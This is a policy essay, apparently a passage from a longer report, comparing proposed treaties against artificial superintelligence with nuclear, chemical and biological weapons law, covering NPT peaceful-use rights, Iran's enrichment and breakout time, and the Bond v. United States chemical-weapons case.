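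A passport shows who a customer is, but it is weak evidence of what they will do. Even a respectable security firm could employ a criminal. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can watch for requests that don't fit the customer's stated purpose and cut off access. This gives it an advantage over a chemical supplier, which can't see how its chlorine is used after delivery. The vendor loses that advantage when people download the model and run it themselves.

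These programmes control the use of finished models, so they could help enforce the specimen clause's bans on weapons design and hacking. They would do little about ASI, because the company that checks its customers' purposes also trains the next model, and nobody in the programme checks the company.

### What each arrangement costs

Lawful developers would prefer the accuser to prove everything, because they could then start work without waiting and keep their methods secret. But the biological convention has worked more or less this way, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. An AI laboratory would be at least as easy to hide once its computers were in place, so an agreement that required the accuser to prove purpose would probably catch only violators who were careless or talked about their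 work.

Requiring developers to show what their work is for makes enforcement easier but can be expensive for them. If a company rents 1,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, a 30-day wait for approval costs it $1.8 million in idle hardware. A large firm can afford that and employ people to prepare the paperwork, while a start-up may give up.

The loss of secrecy could be even greater. Under the MIRI draft, American companies would have to show their training code to Chinese inspectors, and vice versa. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember a clever idea. Managed access might help. A company could let inspectors run agreed tests on its code in a sealed room without reading all of it, but would have to offer another check if the tests left a doubt.

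A sensible compromise would require the developer to produce evidence and the accuser to prove a violation. The agreement would list the records a developer must keep, such as logs of chip use, copies of the training code and the results of safety tests. Missing records would justify an inspection or a temporary halt but would not by themselves prove that the developer aimed to build ASI. The accuser would need stronger evidence for a criminal charge, and stronger evidence still for a military attack, because nobody can undo an attack if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

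The agreement would also need to say what happens if officials don't decide within 30 days. For a small training run with complete records, their silence could count as approval. For a run near the upper limit, it should count as refusal, because a mistake could be far more dangerous. The developer should then be able to demand written reasons and a second opinion.

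## Peaceful-use rights and the capability they leave behind

Under the MIRI draft, a company must ask permission to train a mid-sized model. Governments have a stronger claim to nuclear power, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right". They might want the same promise in an AI agreement, but the nuclear right has allowed some countries to come close to building a bomb through lawful work.

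The treaty divides its 191 parties into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear devices before 1967, and they may keep their weapons while they negotiate on disarmament. The others promise in Article II not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, which rules out even nuclear explosives for digging canals. Article III requires them to accept safeguards, which are checks by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors for any diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

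In return, Article IV protects the right of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out. Parties must exercise this right in conformity with Articles I and II. The article's second paragraph calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

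Critics think the bargain was a mistake. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s, had already spread dual-use nuclear technology around the world. It says the treaty's negotiators first concentrated on keeping weapons from smaller states, but midway through they turned to restraining the superpowers' arsenals and recognised the "inalienable" right as a result.

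### Enrichment and the meaning of "manufacture"

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Power reactors typically need less than 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so it matters whether the right in Article IV includes enrichment.

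Iran has long maintained that it does. Its envoy defended the country's nuclear rights at the UN General Assembly in October 2026, according to *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Ford (2005), then a State Department official, gave the American view in *NPT Article IV*. He told a review conference, which the parties hold about every five years, that the treaty does not address whether they may develop the full nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment. He added that no country has a right to receive any particular technology from another.

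Ford's argument about suppliers is strong, because "fullest possible" leaves them some discretion. His argument from silence is weaker against a country that builds its own centrifuges, because governments may generally do what no treaty forbids. But the right is less absolute than "inalienable" suggests. In 2008 the UN Security Council acknowledged Iran's rights under Article IV in a resolution that also upheld the Council's order that Iran stop enriching. Under the UN Charter, such an order overrides other treaties.

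The parties also disagree about when "manufacture" begins. On the narrowest reading, a country could make every part of a bomb and stay within the law until it put them together. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, rejected that reading in a July 1968 statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reprints the statement.

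Foster said that the United States could not write a comprehensive definition, but that facts showing an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. His two examples were building a prototype and making components that "could only have relevance" to such a device. He then listed activities that would not in themselves be violations if inspectors had access, including enriching uranium, stockpiling bomb-usable material for a peaceful programme and studying plutonium metal. He said safeguards would help allay suspicion but would not settle whether an activity was lawful.

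Foster's approach is close to the general purpose criterion, but it doesn't test whether the types and quantities held fit the stated purpose. A chemical company has to explain why it holds 160 tonnes of a poison, but under Foster's list a government may stockpile bomb-usable uranium "in connection with a peaceful program". Neither he nor the treaty specifies how much a peaceful programme needs.

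In 2005 the State Department used this approach to accuse Iran of breaking Article II. It pointed to nearly 20 years of secrecy, hidden purchasing networks and the lack of a reasonable economic case for the programme, and concluded that Iran "is pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons". Two years later American intelligence agencies judged that Iran's military had worked on a weapon but had stopped in the autumn of 2003. The department had correctly inferred Iran's earlier purpose from evidence that mostly predated 2004, but that purpose had apparently changed by the time it published. The Congressional Research Service notes that not all experts accept that a government's apparent intentions can establish a violation of Article II.

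### How lawful work shortens the route to a bomb

Latent capability is the ability, gained through lawful work, to make a banned weapon quickly. Governments knew about it when they negotiated the treaty. In 1968 officials at Australia's Atomic Energy Commission were confident that they could build a bomb "on short notice", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, and the prime minister did not want to give up that option for 25 years.

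With uranium, anyone can calculate how much of the route a lawful programme covers. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work required is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the starting material. The target in this example is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that it can't rule out could be enough for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The table assumes a plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year and discards waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

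| Starting material | Uranium needed | Share of the work already done | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7 per cent | 6,060 kg | None | 13 months |
| Power reactor fuel, 5 per cent | 530 kg | 71 per cent | 16 weeks |
| Research reactor fuel, 20 per cent | 126 kg | 90 per cent | 5 weeks |
| Uranium at 60 per cent | 42 kg | 98 per cent | 9 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning, because the plant has to process so much material. To make one kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent, it takes in more than 11 kilograms of natural uranium and discards the rest. A country that makes fuel for its power stations has therefore done over two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb, and may not have broken any rule. It would still have to reconnect the centrifuges, finish the enrichment, turn the gas into metal and build the weapon.

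Breakout time is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six governments was designed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. It capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, and limited its main plant to 5,060 centrifuges of an early type. The NPT has no quantity test, so the negotiators in effect wrote one for Iran alone.

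The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, arguing that the deal allowed it to do so once American sanctions returned. By May 2025 American military intelligence put the breakout time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. The agency's figures normally count only the uranium in the gas. If this figure does too, the stock contains more than ten significant quantities.

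American intelligence agencies still said in 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Past officials had thought it would need between several months and a year to build one, even with enough enriched uranium. But Iran had already done most of the enrichment, which is the slow part, in plants that inspectors visited. This enrichment exceeded the limits of the 2015 deal, but whether it broke Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on what the uranium was for.

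### What inspectors count and what they infer

A government under safeguards declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check whether any is missing. In 2022 they measured uranium that Iran had dissolved at a conversion plant and found that the amount did not match Iran's declaration. Figures that Iran later supplied and then withdrew suggested that it had under-reported the uranium at a laboratory almost 20 years earlier. An American ambassador, Laura Holgate, raised the possibility that some uranium metal was still missing. She asked "to what purpose was that metal put?", a question the inspectors could not answer from their measurements.

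The agency also has limited authority over weapons work that involves no nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director, said in 2005 that it had no mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization". Governments have to infer a programme's purpose from other evidence. Ford lists undeclared plants, front companies, forged paperwork, unusually heavy security and a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but has "great coherence for weapons purposes".

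Japan shows how much the inference matters. It has an enrichment plant and owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium separated from used reactor fuel. It keeps over eight tonnes at home and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is eight kilograms, so the domestic stock alone exceeds 1,000 significant quantities. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to use in a bomb than the military kind, but the agency counts both the same way. By this measure, Japan's latent capability is far greater than Iran's has ever been.

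Few governments treat Japan as a suspect. It has a large nuclear power industry, so its fuel plants have an obvious civilian purpose, and it has long applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. It also has a policy of holding no plutonium without a specified use, although critics doubt that its reactors will burn the stock soon. Iran, by contrast, hid facilities for years and has never ratified its own Additional Protocol. Its one working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, does not need uranium enriched to anywhere near 60 per cent.

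Politics also plays a part, since Japan is an American ally and Iran is an adversary, but most of the difference has a basis in their records and in how well their stocks fit their power industries. But a record is evidence only of what past governments wanted, and a future Japanese government with different aims would already have the plutonium.

### Iran after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

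Britain, France and Germany then used a mechanism in the 2015 arrangements to restore UN sanctions on 27 September 2025. China, Russia and Iran deny that the three governments had the right to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April.

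The war also wrecked the NPT review conference in New York, which ended without agreement on 22 May 2026, the third such failure in a row (Lederer, 2026, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a disputed paragraph on Iran's non-compliance, which also said that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegate complained that Iran had enriched uranium "to levels with no civilian purpose" (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*). Some reactors do run on highly enriched uranium, so this is too strong as a general statement, but Iran has not given a convincing civilian reason for a stock of this size. Six months later, the parties were still divided over peaceful use, among other issues (Khotcholava,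 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*).

In June Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The head of the IAEA expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But the talks that followed missed their August deadline for a final deal, and in September the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council. As of 19 November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the latest quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for. Iran's foreign minister had said in March that it was under the rubble, and Iran refuses to send it abroad.

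The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, since centrifuges are hard to replace. But they also ended the inspections that would have shown by how much, and they could not remove what Iranian engineers had learned. Before the strikes, American officials had concluded that returning to the 2015 limits would not restore the full year of breakout time, because Iran had since learned to run better centrifuges.

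### What a right to peaceful AI would do

A peaceful-use right could help attract members. The United States and China would run the MIRI agreement at first, and most other countries would give up the chance to catch up with them. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear work and the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry, and suggest that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications. Scher and colleagues propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for countries that still refused to join. A government might reasonably prefer a guaranteed right over such an offer, because the leading members could withdraw the offer after an unrelated dispute.

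The right would also protect civilian models. Suppose Brazil's hospitals depend on a model that reads X-rays, and officials order the data centre running it to shut down because they cannot monitor its chips well enough. If Brazil merely had permission to run the model, it could only ask the officials to reconsider. With a right to peaceful use, it could demand reasons and perhaps a replacement service until the monitoring improved.

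The danger is that the right would also legitimize large stocks of chips, model weights (the parameters set by training) and expertise. Suppose a health service runs 10,000 H100 chips to diagnose patients. Its engineers would already know how to run the machines. Scher and colleagues' estimate for a 16-chip cluster implies roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip. At that rate, if the engineers switched all the chips to training, they would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours and reach 10²⁵ in about 12 days.

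Existing models would give a head start on prohibited training, much as reactor fuel does on a bomb. The MIRI draft preserves access to current AI applications, and some current models used more training compute than it allows for new ones. Scher and colleagues put gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory that continued training it to 10²⁵ FLOP would start with half the computation done.

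These times measure only how fast someone could cross a legal limit. The physics of a chain reaction determines roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computation would produce ASI. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for that reason. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the same limit more capable over time. An AI agreement would therefore have no equivalent of the significant quantity, and its officials could not calculate a true breakout time. They would need a wider safety margin than nuclear inspectors do, which would burden lawful users more.

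### Chips can be counted, but weights can be copied

Nuclear inspectors check that the material now in a store equals what was there before, plus what arrived, minus what left. If a thief takes ten kilograms of uranium, the store will be ten kilograms short, and inspectors can detect the loss if their measurements are accurate enough.

Model weights have no such balance, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 240 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector who found the original in place could not tell how many copies existed. Once a developer has published the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B, counting copies is pointless.

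Chips are much more like centrifuges, because they are expensive, few companies can make them, and training a large model takes thousands of them. The MIRI draft therefore concentrates on finding chips and monitoring all but the smallest groups of them, so that inspectors can try to tell whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. This goes further than safeguards do for uranium, because inspectors would check how the chips are used as well as account for them.

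The difference also affects what happens after a violation. Ford argued that suppliers should seek the return or elimination of nuclear equipment from a country that breaks the NPT. Officials could also seize chips, but they could never be sure that a government had deleted its last copy of a model's weights, and they couldn't confiscate what its engineers knew. This is a good reason to control weights before they spread and to be cautious about treating a promise to delete them as a remedy.

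### An unconditional right or a supervised one

The case for a strong right to peaceful use is mainly about fairness and trust. If members needed approval from the United States and China to use AI, either country could favour its friends and hold back its commercial rivals. Countries that felt cheated might leave or never join, and their laboratories would then be harder to monitor. A strong right would also discourage officials from banning useful work merely because it is hard to check.

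An unconditional right to peaceful AI work would repeat the weakest part of the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A government could build up chips and expertise for declared civilian work, then decide to build a banned system once it was within reach. Inspectors who began supervising after the build-up might detect that decision too late. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country leaving an AI agreement could keep the model weights it had copied, and perhaps its data centres too.

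Scher and colleagues propose supervising permitted use from the beginning. Inspectors would have continuing access to large groups of chips and a say over training runs. This fits the risk better than Article IV does, but the supervisors, who are also the leading AI powers, could obstruct honest users.

In 2005 Ford described a possible compromise in which the United States wanted enrichment equipment sold only to countries that already had full-scale plants, while countries that gave up enrichment would get reliable reactor fuel at a reasonable price. Ford said that more than 170 parties had already decided they didn't need enrichment or reprocessing, so most would have lost little. The proposal never became a general treaty rule. It would have permanently separated countries with plants from those without, which is awkward under a treaty that promises peaceful use "without discrimination".

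An AI agreement could adapt the idea by giving every member a right to use approved models but no right to hold the weights or train new ones. Brazil's hospitals could send X-rays to a model in a monitored data centre, much as Brazil might buy reactor fuel from abroad. This should be easier to accept than a fuel contract, since one model can serve many countries and an extra user costs little. But sending patient records abroad raises privacy problems, and a foreign supplier could cut off the service in a crisis. Some of the data centres would therefore have to be in Brazil, under Brazilian privacy law and with inspectors present.

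The agreement should also limit how many chips a member can justify by declaring a civilian use, and require the member to place those chips under outside control if it withdraws. For hospitals, the limit could rise with the number of patients, and it would need to allow some spare capacity for busy days. The hospitals' chips could still train a banned model, so inspectors would have to keep monitoring how they were used.

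## Bond v. United States and purpose clauses in criminal law

If engineers trained a banned model on a health service's chips, an agreement between governments would not by itself let anyone prosecute them. Treaties generally bind states, and a court usually needs a domestic statute before it can punish a person. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires each party to pass criminal laws against what the treaty forbids and to apply them to its own citizens anywhere in the world.

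The simplest way to write such a law is to copy the treaty's definition. The United States largely did this in 1998, and in Bond v. United States (2014) its Supreme Court had to decide whether a woman who had given her rival a chemical burn on the thumb had used a chemical weapon.

Few legislators seem to have considered that possibility. According to the Congressional Research Service's report *Bond v. United States* (2014), senators debating the convention mainly argued about foreign inspectors in American factories and whether the treaty would disarm anyone. They attached pages of conditions to their consent, none of which concerned criminal penalties. Congress then passed the implementing law in a spending bill of more than 900 pages.

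### A definition that reaches the kitchen

Section 229 of the federal criminal code, as printed in the US Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011), makes it a crime for any person to knowingly make, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon. As in the convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it fits a permitted purpose, which can be "any peaceful purpose" related to industry, farming, research, medicine "or other activity". A judge can impose any number of years in prison, but if someone dies, the penalty is death or life imprisonment.

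Congress made a few changes to the treaty's wording, adding executions to the law enforcement exception and exempting pepper spray and similar devices for self-defence. The definition covered pepper spray because it temporarily disables people, so without the exemption its owners might have had to argue that self-defence is a peaceful purpose. Congress did nothing about the other everyday products that the definition covered.

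The trouble comes with ordinary products such as bleach. Cleaning a bath with it is a peaceful purpose, but pouring it on a neighbour's roses out of spite arguably is not. On a literal reading, the bleach is then a chemical weapon, even though no person or animal was in danger. Almost any malicious use of a household product could be a weapons crime on that reading.

This breadth does little harm in a treaty, because no government would demand an international inspection over something as minor as roses. But a prosecutor can charge anyone whose conduct fits the words of a statute.

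### Carol Bond's case

Chief Justice John Roberts set out the facts of *Bond v. United States* in his opinion for the US Supreme Court. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered in 2006 that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and ordered potassium dichromate, a photo-printing chemical, from Amazon. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses. Over about seven months, Bond went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread them on the car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give Haynes a rash.

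The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. She repeatedly called the local police, who took no action. Postal inspectors then put up cameras, which filmed Bond stealing an envelope and stuffing potassium dichromate into the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

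Bond argued that the law intruded on the states' responsibility for ordinary crime. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, first held that she had no standing because only the states could raise this objection. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2011 and sent the case back. Bond then also argued that the exception for "peaceful" purposes covered her conduct, because "peaceful" should mean the opposite of "warlike" and her conduct was not warlike. The Third Circuit rejected both arguments in 2012. Its judges still called the prosecution "a puzzling use of the federal government's power" and complained that the statute made every kitchen cupboard a potential store of chemical weapons.

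### What the Supreme Court decided

All nine justices voted to overturn the weapons conviction in June 2014, but they disagreed about why. Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the statute did not cover what Bond had done. American courts presume that Congress leaves ordinary local crime to the states unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and Roberts found no clear indication in section 229. He thought that the "improbably broad reach" of the definition made it ambiguous, so the court could consider what people normally mean by a chemical weapon, which would not include an irritant on a door knob.

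Roberts wrote that, under the government's reading, a parent tired of asking the children to clean the goldfish tank would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon once he considered poisoning the fish with a few drops of vinegar. The example is a little strained, since a court might well decide that killing one's own fish is a peaceful purpose. But Roberts didn't need it, because Pennsylvania's laws on assault and harassment probably covered Bond's conduct.

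Antonin Scalia, joined on this point by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the statute obviously covered Bond. Her chemicals were toxic and her purpose wasn't peaceful, so they were chemical weapons. In his view, the majority had used consequences it disliked to find an ambiguity that was not in the text. He also warned that nobody could now tell what the law prohibited. He asked whether detergent in a neighbourhood water fountain would count as a chemical weapon if detergent under the sink no longer did.

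These three justices overturned the conviction on constitutional grounds instead. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about a migratory bird treaty, the court had declared that if a treaty is valid, there can be "no dispute" about the validity of a statute that carries it out. Scalia and Thomas argued that Congress's power to help make treaties does not include a power to implement them. Alito thought a treaty could not require Congress to punish conduct that states normally deal with.

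The majority did not rule on any of this, so *Holland* remains the law. It also did not decide whether the convention itself covers conduct like Bond's, although Roberts doubted that it does. It decided only how to read section 229.

### Was the narrow reading right?

Few commentators have praised the majority's handling of the text. According to a commentary from Marquette Law School, Bond's offence was a poor match for the law's purposes, but her conduct did seem to fall within the law's literal terms. A writer for the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power, partly defended the majority. He or she argued that the case had seemed odd from the start, because an international treaty is unlikely to concern local misuse of household chemicals.

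Scalia seems right about the statute's wording. A definition can be very broad without being unclear, and legislators write definitions so that courts will not fall back on ordinary meaning. But his solution would have protected Bond by limiting Congress's power to implement any treaty, which is a large change to make just to correct one badly drafted crime. Bond's own argument about "warlike" conduct was closer to the text than the majority's. It might have made the crime too narrow, though, since a man who releases poison in a hospital isn't fighting a war either.

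That case soon arose in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Kimber* (2015). Martin Kimber, a pharmacist who resented his hospital bill, drove 50 miles to a medical centre in Albany, New York, four times between March 2011 and March 2012 and scattered several pounds of liquid mercury there. The first attack closed the emergency room. In the last, he put mercury in a salad bar, a toaster and a container of chicken. Nobody suffered mercury poisoning. Kimber argued that his crime, like Bond's, was a local one committed with a chemical anyone could buy.

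The judges upheld Kimber's conviction and 14-year sentence. They looked at the chemical and how he had used it, and gave most weight to the harm he could have caused. Heated mercury gives off a vapour that damages the nervous system, many people used the cafeteria, and the hospital was the only trauma centre within 150 miles. Kimber had also admitted that he wanted to frighten people away, which the court described as terrorism.

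In the same year, the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction in *United States v. Fries* (2015) for setting off chlorine bombs that forced a whole neighbourhood to evacuate. The court explained that this conduct could have severely harmed many people, whereas Bond had slightly injured one. The two rulings answer part of Scalia's question. Poisoning a public water fountain would probably be a weapons crime, because anyone might drink from it. The outcome is harder to predict for someone who used a moderately dangerous chemical on a family of five.

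The uncertainty still affects prosecutors. After a December 2025 executive order treated fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction, a contributor to Lawfare examined the statutes prosecutors might use against traffickers. Section 229 seemed the best option because it does not require a device, but the ruling in *Bond* had significantly curtailed "adventurous uses" of it.

### The biological weapons statute

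Congress handled germs differently, splitting the general purpose criterion into two crimes in section 175 of the US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Developing, acquiring or possessing a germ or toxin "for use as a weapon" carries up to life in prison. Possessing a type or quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify carries up to ten years. Congress added this lesser crime in October 2001 and excluded from it germs and toxins still in their natural surroundings.

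The lesser crime covers a hobbyist who keeps a flask of anthrax and can't explain why he has it. A prosecutor can charge him without proving that he planned an attack, and a judge can't give him a life sentence. Section 229 has no lesser crime, so keeping a chemical without being able to explain it falls under the same offence as planning a massacre with one.

The more serious crime is still broader than it looks. Before 2001, the definition of "for use as a weapon" excluded peaceful purposes but did not specify what it included. Since then it has included every purpose that is not peaceful, much like the chemical definition. It has caused less trouble than the chemical definition, mainly because few people keep deadly toxins at home.

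In 2014, Cheng Le tried to buy ricin on a hidden online market from a seller who secretly worked for the FBI. He ordered a bottle of vitamin pills with one poisoned pill among them, and wrote that he had buyers lining up. He received 16 years in prison, including time for identity theft. On appeal, he argued that his case was like Bond's because his crime would at most have helped with a local murder. The judges disagreed, partly because he had used the internet and the post, and partly because ricin is so deadly that ordinary speakers would call it a biological weapon.

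They also held that Congress could ban trade in such weapons under its power over interstate commerce, an argument the government had given up in Bond's case. That argument would be much stronger for an AI law aimed at companies, because chips and cloud computing are sold across state lines. Congress could therefore probably enforce an AI treaty without settling how far the treaty power extends.

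### Who an AI offence would catch

If a legislature copied the specimen AI clause into its criminal code, a teenager who asked a chatbot to help him get into a classmate's email would be doing prohibited AI work under paragraph 2(b), because he would be using a model to break into a computer system without its owner's consent. The clause would put this in the same category as designing a nerve agent. His case would resemble Carol Bond's, and ordinary hacking law can deal with it.

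The clause is at least narrower than section 229, because it names the banned purposes. If it had instead permitted only "peaceful purposes", someone who used a chatbot to write a cruel anonymous letter might also have committed a treaty crime.

ControlAI's draft bill wouldn't cover the teenager, because he doesn't try to improve a model, but it could cover people who make only minor improvements. For example, a student might fine-tune a free model with 7 billion parameters on 50 million fragments of text, so that it can solve classroom hacking exercises without help. This would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times less than the lowest limit in the MIRI draft. If the model's success rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent, it would still be far below that of models anyone can already rent.

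The improvement could still be "material", because the expert test in clause 13 covers only that system's own ability and doesn't compare it with other systems. Clause 7 would then treat the student's work as facilitating ASI. A prosecutor who proves the improvement doesn't have to meet the demanding definition of ASI, which requires a system that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The student's lawyer could reply that, although clause 5 describes these skills in general as indicating that ASI is near, progress in so weak a model does not indicate this. That is a reasonable argument, but a student shouldn't have to rely on it to avoid a possible life sentence.

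An open-source maintainer, who looks after software that anyone may use and change, is at greater risk under clause 14. Suppose her program helps researchers run training experiments, and she adds a feature that lets an AI system choose and run the next experiment without approval. She commits the offence if her aim is to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research this way, even if she works alone and unpaid. If she only fixes errors and someone else adds the feature, her aim is different, but she might still be liable under clause 22 for contributing to that person's offence, unless she could establish her defence.

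A security tester who uses a finished model on a bank's network with the bank's permission faces less legal risk, as long as she doesn't also try to improve the model's attacks.

| Person | Clause 7 | Clause 14 | Specimen clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager after a classmate's email | No offence | No offence | Offence |
| Student with a small hacking model | Probably an offence | No offence | Lawful |
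| Maintainer who adds unsupervised experiments | Offence | Offence | Lawful, unless she aims at ASI |
| Security tester with a client's permission | No offence, unless she sets out to improve the model's attacks | No offence | Lawful |

The bill has some safeguards. It requires judges to consider the offender's role and seniority at sentencing, and ministers to create a scheme for people who report accidental results. Prosecutors would also probably ignore most students, but federal prosecutors had the same discretion and still charged Carol Bond. British judges could not use Roberts's reasoning in Bond to spare the student, because Britain has no equivalent of the presumption that Congress leaves ordinary local crimes to the states. They do tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, but the bill's definition of "material improvement" is fairly clear on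 these facts.

### Ways to narrow the offence

A severity threshold could remedy this by limiting the crime to work that could kill or seriously injure many people, or disable essential services. Kimber's case shows why the test should be potential harm, since it was only luck that nobody fell ill. The threshold would exclude the teenager and the student. It would also exclude a criminal who used a model for thousands of small thefts, unless the law added up the losses. It is also hard to apply to ASI, because the early research hurts nobody, and a prosecutor might be unable to prove the danger until it was too late to prevent it.

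A specific-intent element would require proof that the accused aimed at a particular result, beyond intending the act itself. A requirement of intent to harm would still have covered Bond, who wanted to hurt Haynes. To exclude cases like hers, a law would have to require intent to cause mass harm or terror, or, in the case of AI, intent to create ASI.

This remedy would fail to cover people who cause disasters they don't intend. A related American statute on weapons of mass destruction covers chemical weapons "designed or intended to cause death". Lawfare says this wording makes it hard to use the statute against fentanyl traffickers, since nobody designs or sells the drug as a weapon. Traffickers want to sell the drug, even though it kills many of their customers. A company that automates AI research to save money, without aiming at ASI, would escape in the same way.

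A size floor would exempt anyone whose work used less than a set amount of computing power. It is easy to apply, but the law must specify what to count. Training the student's free model on perhaps 2 trillion fragments of text took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. If this counted toward his total, he would exceed the lowest MIRI limit before he started. The floor should therefore count only the computing power the accused added. But such a floor would also exempt a terrorist who made a small change to a large free model so that it designed poisons, and a researcher who discovered a dangerous training method on a laptop.

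Licensing would move most of the burden from individuals to firms. A company would need a licence for large training runs or for research on automating AI development, and the main crime would be working without one. American law already treats the most dangerous germs in a similar way. Anyone who transfers one to a person they have reasonable cause to believe is unregistered can go to prison for up to five years, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that either of them planned an attack. If licensing applied only to firms, the student and the maintainer could ignore it, but so could a small group of capable researchers who never formed a company. A licensed firm might treat fines as a business expense. Licensing would also do nothing about an employee who misused a lawful model, so the law would still need some crimes for individuals.

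A combination would leave fewer gaps. An AI agreement could keep a broad ban for governments and require a narrower set of crimes for people:

> 1. Each Party shall make it a serious crime to do prohibited AI work with intent to kill or seriously injure many people, disable essential services or create artificial superintelligence.
> 2. Each Party shall make it a lesser crime to direct a training run above the agreed size without a licence, whatever its purpose.
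> 3. A Party may deal with other prohibited AI work through its ordinary criminal law if that law provides an effective penalty.

Paragraph 1 covers the terrorist with a small model, paragraph 2 covers the company whose purpose nobody can prove, and paragraph 3 covers the teenager. Like the chemical convention, paragraph 3 leaves each country to enforce the treaty through its own legal system. A government could abuse this by keeping its penalties weak, so other members would need to review its laws.

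The programme to automate AI research could still escape the ban if its managers did not aim at ASI and kept every training run below the agreed size. Clause 14 would cover it, but would also threaten the maintainer with life in prison. A drafter could limit clause 14 to organisations with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips, with penalties for the organisation and its directors. The maintainer would then face no penalty, although a large laboratory could still use the feature she wrote.

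## How law reads purpose from design

Carol Bond's chemicals had ordinary uses, so a court could judge their purpose only from what she did with them. But a letter bomb is useful only for injuring whoever opens it, and a court can see this without knowing who made it. Lawyers use the term "objective purpose" for what a thing is for, judged from its features, instructions and marketing, without proof of anyone's state of mind. The chemical convention already relies on objective purpose for munitions, such as empty shells made to carry sarin.

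Inspectors under an AI agreement could infer a product's purpose in the same way. They can read its manual and advertisements, even though they may never learn what the developer's managers privately wanted. How much they can infer depends partly on how the ban describes what it prohibits.

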